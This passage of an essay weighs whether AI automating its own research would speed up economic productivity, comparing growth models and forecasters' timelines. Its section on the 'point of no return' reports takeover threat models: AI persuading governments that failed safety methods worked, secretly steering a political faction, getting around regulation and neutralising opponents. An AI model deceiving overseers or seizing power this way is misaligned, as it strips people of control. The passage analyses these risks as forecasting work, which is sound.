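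The extrapolation therefore depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, which we can't tell from METR's doubling. It also requires that experiments not become a bottleneck, and that progress on well-specified tasks carry over to choosing research directions and other work that is hard to grade. Cotra rightly calls the extrapolation "naive". Her milestones, described earlier, had AI research reaching supremacy only around 2031, though she thinks METR's findings point to much earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and got a slower schedule, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Full automation would then arrive slightly after Cotra's date for superintelligence.

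Cotra notes that even holding the present pace of progress requires AI's uplift to researchers to keep rising. That rise may have to be steep. Suppose that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. To sustain that, research effort must also grow 2.5 times as fast. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, effort used to triple each year, so it would now have to grow about 16-fold a year (3 to the power of 2.5). If chips and staff each continue to triple, and labour and chips have equal weight, AI's uplift must grow 27-fold every year just to prevent a slowdown, and by more than that for progress to keep accelerating.

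The available reports suggest slower growth than that. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April and, informally, about a twelvefold one by November, which amounts to six- to sevenfold growth a year. If the uplift kept growing at that rate, overall progress would settle at about 1.6 times its old pace. These self-reports are too unreliable to refute Cotra, and the calculation may overstate how fast ideas run out. But a laboratory could measure the uplift regularly, and if it grew only severalfold in a year, the case for compounding would be much weaker.

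The clearest test is how fast models improve. On the earlier estimate, Anthropic's models have been gaining about 29 index points a year. If they gain another 29 or so by November 2027, AI will have made research faster without setting off an explosion. Gains that accelerated with each new generation of models would support Cotra, especially if training compute grew no faster than before. Evidence against her would include AI researchers spending more and more of their time waiting for chips, or benchmark scores rising sharply while models remained poor at choosing what to study. Superintelligence by that date would vindicate her. If it hasn't arrived, the one-year extrapolation will have been wrong, but a loop that takes three or five years would still be possible.

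## Would faster AI progress raise productivity across the economy?

Faster AI progress would very probably raise productivity growth, but economists' estimates of the gain range from a tenth of a percentage point a year to explosive growth. AI laboratories employ too few people for their own efficiency to affect national figures much. Total factor productivity (TFP) would rise noticeably only if better AI helped the rest of the economy, either by speeding up research in fields such as medicine and engineering or by doing ordinary work more cheaply.

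### How much does research add to growth?

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly emphasise research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases. In the Epoch AI article mentioned earlier, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that this emphasis is wrong and that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work.

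Erdil and Barnett begin with growth accounting. American TFP grew by 0.8 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 points of that to research and development paid for by private firms. Government pays for about a quarter of all research, but the benefits of public research spread more widely. Based on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, Erdil and Barnett credit it with another quarter of TFP growth. Private and public research together therefore added 0.4 points a year, which accounted for half of TFP growth and about a fifth of the 1.9 percent annual growth in output per hour.

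Additional capital explains about half of productivity growth. The rest comes from sources such as better management, practice, and firms copying each other's methods. American spending also favours capital, at about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion for private research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

The figure of a fifth is reasonable as accounting, but it understates how much growth the economy would lose without research. Firms buy new machines partly because research has made them worth buying. If output eventually grows twice as fast as TFP, as assumed earlier, 0.4 points of TFP growth from research would add about 0.8 points to growth in output per hour, more than two-fifths of the total.

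Past averages are also a poor guide to a world in which research is suddenly abundant. If everything else stayed the same, research would have to contribute 2 points a year to TFP growth, instead of 0.4, to reach the bottom of the economists' threshold of 2.4 percent. That is five times its past contribution, and the top of the range would take nine times. Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. About three would be enough to reach the bottom of the threshold.

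Their comparison of research with ordinary labour depends on how many AI workers there are. They estimate that 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of 1 percent more research. But measured by total pay, the research workforce is only about a twentieth the size of the general workforce, so enough AI workers to enlarge the general workforce by 1 percent could enlarge the research workforce by 20 percent. That would eventually raise output by a little over 2 percent, though the gain would take years to arrive and would be smaller if the new researchers lacked equipment. Still, while AI workers are scarce, society as a whole seems to benefit more from using them in research.

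Research may not be the better use of AI systems for the company that owns them. Most of the benefit of a discovery goes to customers, imitators and later researchers, while a firm that automates its accounts department keeps much of the saving. Erdil and Barnett are probably right that AI will earn most of its revenue from ordinary work, but most of the growth could still come from research.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The other four include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do all of this, they expect it to be able to do most other jobs too.

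There is good reason not to expect cancer research to speed up as much as AI research has. AI researchers work mostly on computers, can tolerate many failed attempts, and face little regulation. They are also very expensive to employ, so their companies have a strong reason to automate the work early. In cancer research, AI can shorten the analysis and the writing, but cells in the laboratory take as long to grow as before. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

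Having many AI researchers may also help less than it sounds. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because researchers can work at the same time only on problems that don't depend on each other's results. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though probably a later one.

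### What if half of all work became free?

Suppose an economy needs office work and physical work, each of which receives half of all income. AI then makes office work free and unlimited. How much more the economy can produce depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. With an elasticity of 0.5, and everything set to 1 at the start, the formula is simple:

output = 1 / (0.5/office work + 0.5/physical work)

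Doubling the amount of office work raises output by a third, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 82 percent. Even an unlimited amount would only double output. Further growth requires more physical work, because office work can't replace tasks such as unloading a lorry.

Doubling is the limit only if the former office staff stop working. If they all switched to physical work, did it just as well and had enough equipment, there would be twice as much physical work and output would double again. The next table gives final output, as a multiple of the original, for other elasticities.

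| Elasticity | Office staff stop working | Office staff do physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), using an elasticity of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 1 percent. They then assume that half of all pay, or a third of GDP, goes to cognitive work that people could do remotely. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by 18 percent.

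They describe this gain as quite small, but it is large enough to matter for the economists' threshold. It requires no additional capital or labour, so growth accounting would record all of it as TFP. Spread evenly over ten years, it would add about 1.7 points a year to the usual 0.8, bringing TFP growth to 2.5 percent, the bottom of the range. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the gain would be 50 percent and TFP growth would be almost 5 percent a year, above the top of the range. The calculation also leaves out anything useful that the displaced office workers went on to do. However, growth would fall back after the ten years unless AI began to do other work.

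Bottlenecks of this kind already affect jobs that AI has partly taken over. Jones (2026) gives the example of radiology in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Today there are more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

Software companies could run into the same problem. Before a company releases a program, somebody has to decide what the program should do, test it and approve it, and faster coding does little to speed up these steps. Suppose AI lets a company write 2.8 times as much code. If coding makes up half the cost of a release and the elasticity is 0.3, the company can make only 1.3 times as many releases.

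Even with a higher elasticity of 1, which sets no fixed limit, the gain shrinks just as much if coding makes up only a quarter of the cost. In either case, the growth in code would greatly overstate the growth in useful software.

### What does past automation suggest?

Jones and Tonetti base their low elasticity partly on historical data. Computers now do far more than they did in 2000, yet their share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent to 3 percent. As in Nordhaus's tests, a falling share suggests an elasticity below 1. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are generally below 1 too, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still.

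Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as a fixed list of essential tasks, each done by either people or machines. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker barely does. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated nothing more after 1950, at least 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would not have happened, because machines would have kept improving only at tasks that mattered less and less.

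For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks and judge each one. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti rightly call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving little evidence that automation drove growth.

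They then project growth in two cases. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the past | The whole economy becomes like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
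| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Automation makes growth accelerate in both cases, because better machines help to produce ideas as well as goods, and new ideas lead to more automation. But the tasks that people still do slow this acceleration for decades. Jones sums up the result as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" According to a personal blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in the faster case reaches 13 percent by 2040 in a later version of the simulations, with an elasticity of 0.2.

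The two cases lead to very different futures, so it matters a lot which one readers have in mind. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) treats the slower case, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, as typical of what economists write. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar lesson from an article by Jones. In the faster case, growth would be well within the economists' range by the early 2030s. But that case begins with growth of 4.2 percent a year, roughly twice the recent rate, so it can't describe the economy so far and could only describe one that AI is about to change.

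Other economists have made forecasts over shorter periods. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth over the next decade. They also cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points. Even the higher estimate would raise TFP growth to only about 1.5 percent a year.

### Automating production and automating research

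*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the survey of growth models mentioned earlier, concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. It also finds that automating research might not transform growth by itself, even though discoveries make everything else more productive.

The reason is that self-replicating machines don't run short of workers. When machines do all the work, including making more machines, the economy grows at a rate of:

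growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − wear and tear

If a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year, people reinvest 30 percent of that output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year, growth is 25 percent a year. Growth continues at that rate even if nobody makes another discovery, and each improvement in the machines raises it.

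The result depends on how productive the machines are. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, a dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year, and Americans invest 20 percent of output. With those numbers, the same formula gives growth of only 3 percent. Full automation would produce explosive growth only if machines also became cheaper or better, or if people saved much more. This seems likely, since machines that could replace every worker would be far more useful than today's, but it isn't guaranteed.

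Automating research alone works differently, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research in the economy while people still do much of the production. Following Bloom and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti assume that 3 percent more research improves technology by about 1 percent. If labour receives 60 percent of income, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by about 1.7 percent once firms have bought more machines. Spending the same share of this larger output on AI researchers buys 1.7 percent more research, which improves technology by another 0.56 percent.

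The next round adds 0.56 of that, or about 0.3 percent, and later rounds keep shrinking in the same proportion, so all the rounds together amount to about 2.3 times the original gain. The loop would sustain itself only if each round were at least as large as the one before. For that to happen on these numbers, labour's share of income would have to fall from 60 percent to about a third, so machines would need to take over production work that now earns around 45 percent of all pay.

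These figures describe research in the economy as a whole. Returns may be much better in AI software, judging by the estimates in the previous section, so AI research could keep accelerating even if research in general did not. The effect on productivity across the economy would then depend on how much the AI sector's gains helped other sectors.

### Could automating 13 percent of tasks be enough?

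*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) presents a model that divides research among sectors such as AI software and computer hardware, and lets progress in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. For instance, better chips can run more AI researchers, who can then design better chips. Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.

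The model also has an economic loop. More output pays for more chips and research, which raise output again. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In other words, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

Whether this happens depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research in each sector runs into diminishing returns, and what share of each sector's tasks AI performs. If AI takes over tasks evenly in every sector, including the research sectors, automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for explosive growth. Growth rises slowly at first, then very quickly as the share approaches 13 percent. At 8 percent, long-run growth has only doubled.

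Computing seems to be the main reason the threshold is far below the 45 percent in the simpler calculation. Returns to chip research have historically diminished much more slowly than returns to other research, so automating a task there does more to sustain the loop. In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues say that automating a task in hardware research brings explosive growth closer by about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of final goods. A forecaster worried about explosive growth should therefore pay particular attention to AI that designs chips, even though chip designers are a tiny part of the workforce.

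An economy barely past the 13 percent threshold could still be many decades from an explosion. But in one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and just 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

Both the 13 percent and the six years assume that the elasticity between tasks is exactly 1, which is the row with no limit in the earlier table. With a lower elasticity, adding more AI workers makes their work less and less valuable, and the loop weakens. This is the main reason the model's conclusions differ so much from Jones and Tonetti's. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, and they state in their column that the 13 percent figure assumes there are none.

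The historical record seems to support Jones and Tonetti. By their count, American firms have automated 13 percent of the remaining human tasks about every eight years since 1950, without setting off explosive growth. If the elasticity were 1, capital's share of income should also have risen as machines took over more of the work. Machines' share of the tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 72 percent in 2000, but capital's share of income went from 35 percent to 33 percent. The counts come from a chatbot, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion. The 13 percent figure is best read as showing how strong the feedback would be without bottlenecks, not as a forecast.

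The two papers are closer on the long run. Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the feedback loop in their own model, where a value above 1 leads to explosive growth. The value is about 2 in the computing case. Even in the case that continues past trends, it is 0.95, which implies growth of 19 percent a year in the very distant future. Bottlenecks delay that growth for so long that nobody alive today would see it.

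### How fast would automation have to be?

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks needn't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give a rough idea of what "fast enough" means. When machines take over some of the tasks people still do, workers can concentrate on the ones that remain, which are the tasks holding output back. As long as labour's share of income stays stable and other sources of growth are negligible:

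growth in output per worker = workers' own improvement + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti assume workers improve by 0.5 percent a year. Under that assumption, and with an elasticity of 0.3, each percentage point of the automation rate adds about 1.4 percentage points of growth.

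| Growth in output per worker | Remaining human tasks automated each year |
|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1.7% (average since 1950) |
| 4.8% (bottom of the economists' range) | 3% |
| 8% (top of the range) | 5% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 30% | 21% |

The economists' threshold is closer than Jones and Tonetti's slower projection suggests. If AI doubled the historical rate of automation throughout the economy and kept it there, output per worker would grow a little over 5 percent a year. The computer industry has already automated its tasks at about 4 percent a year for three decades. Explosive growth would require much faster automation, at 14 percent a year. At that rate, machines would take over half of all remaining human work in under five years, and half of what was left in the next five.

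Better models can take over more tasks only where the model was the obstacle, so firms won't necessarily automate tasks twice as fast even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, as METR estimates. Where a hospital can't legally let software prescribe drugs, or nobody makes a cheap robot with good hands, faster AI progress helps only a little. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing jobs like rewiring a renovated building or calming a confused elderly patient with dementia at night for decades.

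Bayesian Investor thinks machines will be better than people at such jobs by about 2030, wherever the economy needs them for growth, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He argues that a century of data on single-purpose machines can't show what happens when one system can learn almost any task. Most of the data behind Jones and Tonetti's accounting also end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have affected them much. Once robots can do general labour, the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy, and the low elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter.

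This is the best objection to Jones and Tonetti, because they get slow growth by assuming that some tasks will need humans for a long time. If AI could learn every kind of work, it might take over all the remaining tasks within a few years, and past rates of automation would be irrelevant. But the evidence for robots by 2030 is much weaker than the evidence for AI that can write code. The post relies on the growing length of computer tasks that AI can complete and on some promising research on robot dexterity, and it assumes that the trend carries over to physical work. Self-driving cars are a reason to doubt that assumption. They completed a long desert course in a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but more than twenty years later most cars still have human drivers.

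## Which measure would move first, and could the decisive change come before growth?

Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2028, but builders, hospitals and regulators need another ten years to make much use of the results. Someone who only wants to know when incomes will rise can safely wait for the productivity figures, but if people who fear losing control of AI also rely on those figures, they might find out about the change in AI research ten years too late.

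*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) starts from that fear. Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should try to date the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It would probably be a drawn-out period rather than a single day. It could come years before or after economic growth speeds up, so he considered growth a poor guide to it.

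### Why people might lose control first

Better AI would cause both events, but Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect them to require the same abilities or follow after the same delay. This is a good argument that the two dates will differ, but it doesn't settle which comes first. To argue that loss of control could come first, he listed ways it could happen while the world economy was still growing at about 3 percent a year.

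Taking power may be cheaper and quicker than transforming an economy. To replace millions of workers, AI has to cost less than they do, but a political faction might be able to take power with a single brilliant AI that cost a million dollars a day to run. Conquest can also be fast, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, while economic change takes time because new products need factories and their makers have to compete with established firms.

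If its developers' safety methods had failed, AI might not need to seize power. It would only have to persuade governments that the methods had worked, which many respected people would already believe. People could also do the damage themselves. A company that dismissed the risks might use its latest models to win the argument against its critics, or AI persuasion tools might make the public much worse at reasoning about AI.

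Growth could also be slow to start. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. Regulation might keep AI out of the industries it could improve until the AI was powerful enough to get around the rules, a possibility Kokotajlo credits to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Or research might move so fast that by the time one generation of AI had raised growth above 3 percent, a much more dangerous generation would already exist.

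This last possibility seems the most plausible in 2026, because laboratories are improving their models faster while other firms still take years to reorganise around AI. The scenario in which an AI secretly runs a political faction is more speculative, since the AI would need the skill and the inclination to take power.

Kokotajlo also offered European conquest as a historical precedent. For many of the people Europeans conquered, the point of no return came long before growth accelerated. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

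Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this analogy, and a reply in the comments gave another reason for caution. Britain's population had already been growing by about 0.14 percent a year, which doubles a population every 500 years. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. Growth in at least one of the conquering countries was therefore already unusually fast by 1700.

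Kokotajlo conceded that the GDP of the leading countries is a better test than world GDP, because growth should speed up there first. He also accepted that the precedent supported his view less than he had thought. He still expected important changes to happen before growth had risen very far.

In the commenter's modern version of the precedent, American output would double in 15 years and then again in 7, and life would become plainly strange during the second doubling. These doublings correspond to growth of about 4.7 and 10.4 percent a year. The lower rate is almost at the bottom of the economists' range, so in this scenario anyone watching American productivity would have years of warning. American growth in 2026 is still about half the lower rate.

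### Christiano's doubling test

Kokotajlo was arguing partly against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now heads the Alignment Research Center. Christiano argued for gradual change in a 2018 post, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a slow takeoff if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this would be very fast by ordinary standards, because output must grow 19 percent a year to double in four years.

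Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and has almost as large an effect. He therefore expects AI that can raise world output by 50 percent in a year to be built before AI that can double it, probably by some years. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano thinks the best argument for a fast takeoff is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If a slightly worse AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be almost useless, and the economy would barely change until the better one arrived. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies try to make every model useful.

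World history mostly fits the gradual pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long. This seems to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and estimates of output that far back are very rough. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff.

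Gradual progress in AI could look sudden in GDP, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. While AI produces very little, even rapid growth in its output hardly affects the total. Christiano replied with a simple model in which total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. The table applies this model, assuming people's output grows by 3 percent a year. Year 5 is the first year in which total output doubles.

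| AI's output each year | Total growth, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Years 1–4 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | 100% | 2.2-fold: slow takeoff |
| Quadruples | 4% | 5% | 12% | 36% | 100% | 1.7-fold: fast takeoff |

A small difference in the growth of AI's output changes the result of the test, but in both rows total growth rises from about 10 percent to 100 percent within two or three years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore leave governments little time to react to the growth figures.

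Christiano thought AI's output was already more than tripling each year when he wrote the reply. But he expected people and AI to produce more together than separately, so growth would rise earlier than in the model. The post's author considers this effect small enough to ignore. Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 40–50 percent, mostly because of cases close to the boundary.

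Even if a takeoff is slow by this test, people could lose control before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo imagines a government that requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to change the economy quickly. World output then doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, but people have lost control before any of this growth.

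He would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that help people stay in control, such as smaller failures that people can learn from, many different systems and developers, and widespread concern about the risks. These conditions are closer to what he cares about than GDP is, but two observers could easily disagree about whether they had been met.

When the two men discussed the post, Christiano still expected growth to come first, partly because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. But chatbots have so far spread quickly without raising American productivity much, which suggests that quick product development isn't enough to speed up growth.

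Regulation could also weaken the link between AI progress and growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers a world where governments stop very capable AI from transforming housing or medicine. It suggests looking for measures that would have shown computers replacing typists, a change that GDP did not show.

### AI research first, or ordinary jobs first?

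Employment in particular occupations is one such measure, and forecasters disagree about when it should change. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a sequence in which AI takes over AI research and then AI production, and these two fields determine how fast the rest of the economy changes. Workers in other fields might notice little until AI was already much more capable.

Erdil and Barnett predicted almost the reverse in their 2025 article for Epoch AI. They expected companies to use AI for more and more ordinary tasks, mainly because adding chips would keep improving it. AI would displace large numbers of workers in several disruptive waves before it could do everything a researcher does. The public would see this, so opinion about AI would change profoundly well before any explosion in growth or science.

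Their sequence depends on research being harder to automate than most jobs. They examined medical scientists and also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations. It classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or complex computer use. These findings are weaker evidence about AI research, which people do mostly on computers.

Both sequences concern the order of events rather than exact dates. The table shows what each seems to imply for 2025 and 2026.

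| | AI research first | Ordinary jobs first | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | AI speeds up research a lot while still needing people | Progress comes mainly from more chips | Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of AI |
| Coding | AI use grows fastest where it helps AI research | Coding is one of many kinds of work that AI takes over | Laboratories' use of coding agents is growing very fast |
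| White-collar employment | Large losses can wait until AI research is automated | Losses appear across many occupations and keep growing | Effects in economy-wide data are small or hard to attribute to AI |

The best evidence for Cotra's sequence comes from the AI laboratories. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. That is far from full automation, but it is a large change for six months.

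METR's estimate also counts against Erdil and Barnett's claim that progress would come mainly from more chips. Cotra assumes that growth in training compute supplied between a third and a half of past progress. If that is right, and compute has kept growing at the same rate while total progress has become 1.9 times as fast, training compute now accounts for only about 18 to 26 percent of progress. Erdil and Barnett could reply that better algorithms also depend on chips.

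Coding is harder to interpret, since it is a large part of AI research and also an ordinary job for millions of people. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This increase fits Cotra's sequence, but it also fits Erdil and Barnett's if programmers are the first of many office workers to hand over their tasks.

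Other office work seems further from automation than AI research does. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people use in their jobs. But Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers soon, which is close to Cotra's order of events.

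In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues described AI's labour-market effects in macroeconomic data as "relatively muted", even though measured use of AI had grown rapidly. They cite mixed evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. These effects don't look like a series of highly disruptive waves, but Erdil and Barnett allowed several years or even decades for AI to take over jobs, so 2026 may be early in that process.

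A fall in white-collar employment would also be hard to attribute to AI. Firms can shrink their office staff without mass redundancies by not replacing people who leave, which makes it harder for graduates to find work. But high interest rates or earlier overhiring could also lead firms to do this. To attribute the fall to AI, economists would want to see it concentrated in firms and occupations that had adopted AI, compared with similar ones that had not.

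Convincing evidence of job losses wouldn't refute Cotra's sequence, which requires AI research to set the pace but allows some accountants to lose their jobs before AI research is automated. Erdil and Barnett's sequence also allows AI to speed up researchers greatly before it can replace them. The clearest evidence against their sequence would be a laboratory whose AI did all its research while most ordinary office jobs still needed people, which hasn't happened.

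### Forecasts of different events

Cotra remarks that changing the definition can double or triple a forecast. This applies to her own dates for AI research, which range from about 2028 for adequacy to about 2031 for supremacy. Someone could reasonably report either date as her forecast for when AI will "automate AI research".

The same problem makes disagreements between forecasters look larger or smaller than they are. Kokotajlo and Erdil appeared together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) in November 2026, shortly after Christiano appeared in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The table lists some of their forecasts alongside those of Patel, Cotra and Lee.

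| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI is as good as the best human AI researchers | Patel | Within about two years, possibly within months |
| AI research is fully automated | Kokotajlo | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| AI is much better than people at almost everything, if developers don't slow down | Christiano | About a one-in-three chance within a year |
| An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Kokotajlo | More than 50% |
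| The same intelligence explosion before 2029 | Erdil | About 20% |
| AI is at least as good as the best experts in every field | Patel | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| AI can sustain itself without people | Cotra | More likely than not within ten years |
| AI can sustain itself without people | Lee | Median of 50 years, with a 10–20% chance of never |
| Full automation | Erdil | Median of 2040 |

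In the table, Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different events, so the ten-year gap between them is not a direct comparison. AI could outperform every expert in 2030 while there are still too few robots to do all the physical work. Erdil's 20 percent refers to an even narrower event, because it depends on an intelligence explosion. In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years AI would greatly accelerate its own progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data.

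There is still disagreement about how far that feedback loop would go. Kokotajlo gave more than twice the probability that Erdil did to the same event happening before 2029. In a conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee put the chance of AI that can sustain itself within 20 years below 10 percent, while Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten, a gap that better definitions won't remove.

Erdil's views have changed too. In an earlier podcast, he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. In Epoch AI's transcript *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil admits he was too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about laboratories' revenue. Full automation should be at least as hard to reach as substantial growth, so his median of 2040 for full automation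 implies that he now expects substantial growth much sooner than he did before.

Kokotajlo now thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Christiano puts the chance that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and considerably higher if developers move at full speed without precautions. He once expected faster growth to serve as a warning, but if the outcome he gives a one-in-three chance came about, superintelligence would exist before the official TFP figure for 2027 came out.

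This wouldn't necessarily make takeoff fast by Christiano's test. World output might double over the four years after superintelligence arrived and only later double in a single year. The test measures how growth accelerates, so takeoff could count as slow even if people had already lost their chance to influence it.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 describe the economy rather than the arrival of a particular kind of AI. They are not predictions and have no probabilities attached. In the modest scenario, American GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one.

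In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That growth rate would meet the economists' threshold if it lasted, but output would take five years to double, which is slower than Christiano's four-year doubling.

The scenarios also depend on how widely firms use AI, how much it improves each task, and whether it replaces workers or helps them. Patel could therefore be right about AI's abilities in 2030 even if GDP follows the modest scenario.

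Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI. When the researchers put the median answers into their model, GDP rose by about 8 percent by 2030 and employment in cognitive occupations fell by 4 percent. Ordinary Americans thus expect an effect close to the substantial scenario, which is much larger than anything visible now but far from explosive growth.

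In all three scenarios, AI's contribution to research raises output per hour by well under 1 percent by 2030. This seems to favour Erdil and Barnett, but the model's authors regard the figure as a likely lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and can't produce an explosion. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the employment and growth figures for 2026 would look much the same whether the economy was heading for the modest scenario or the extreme one.
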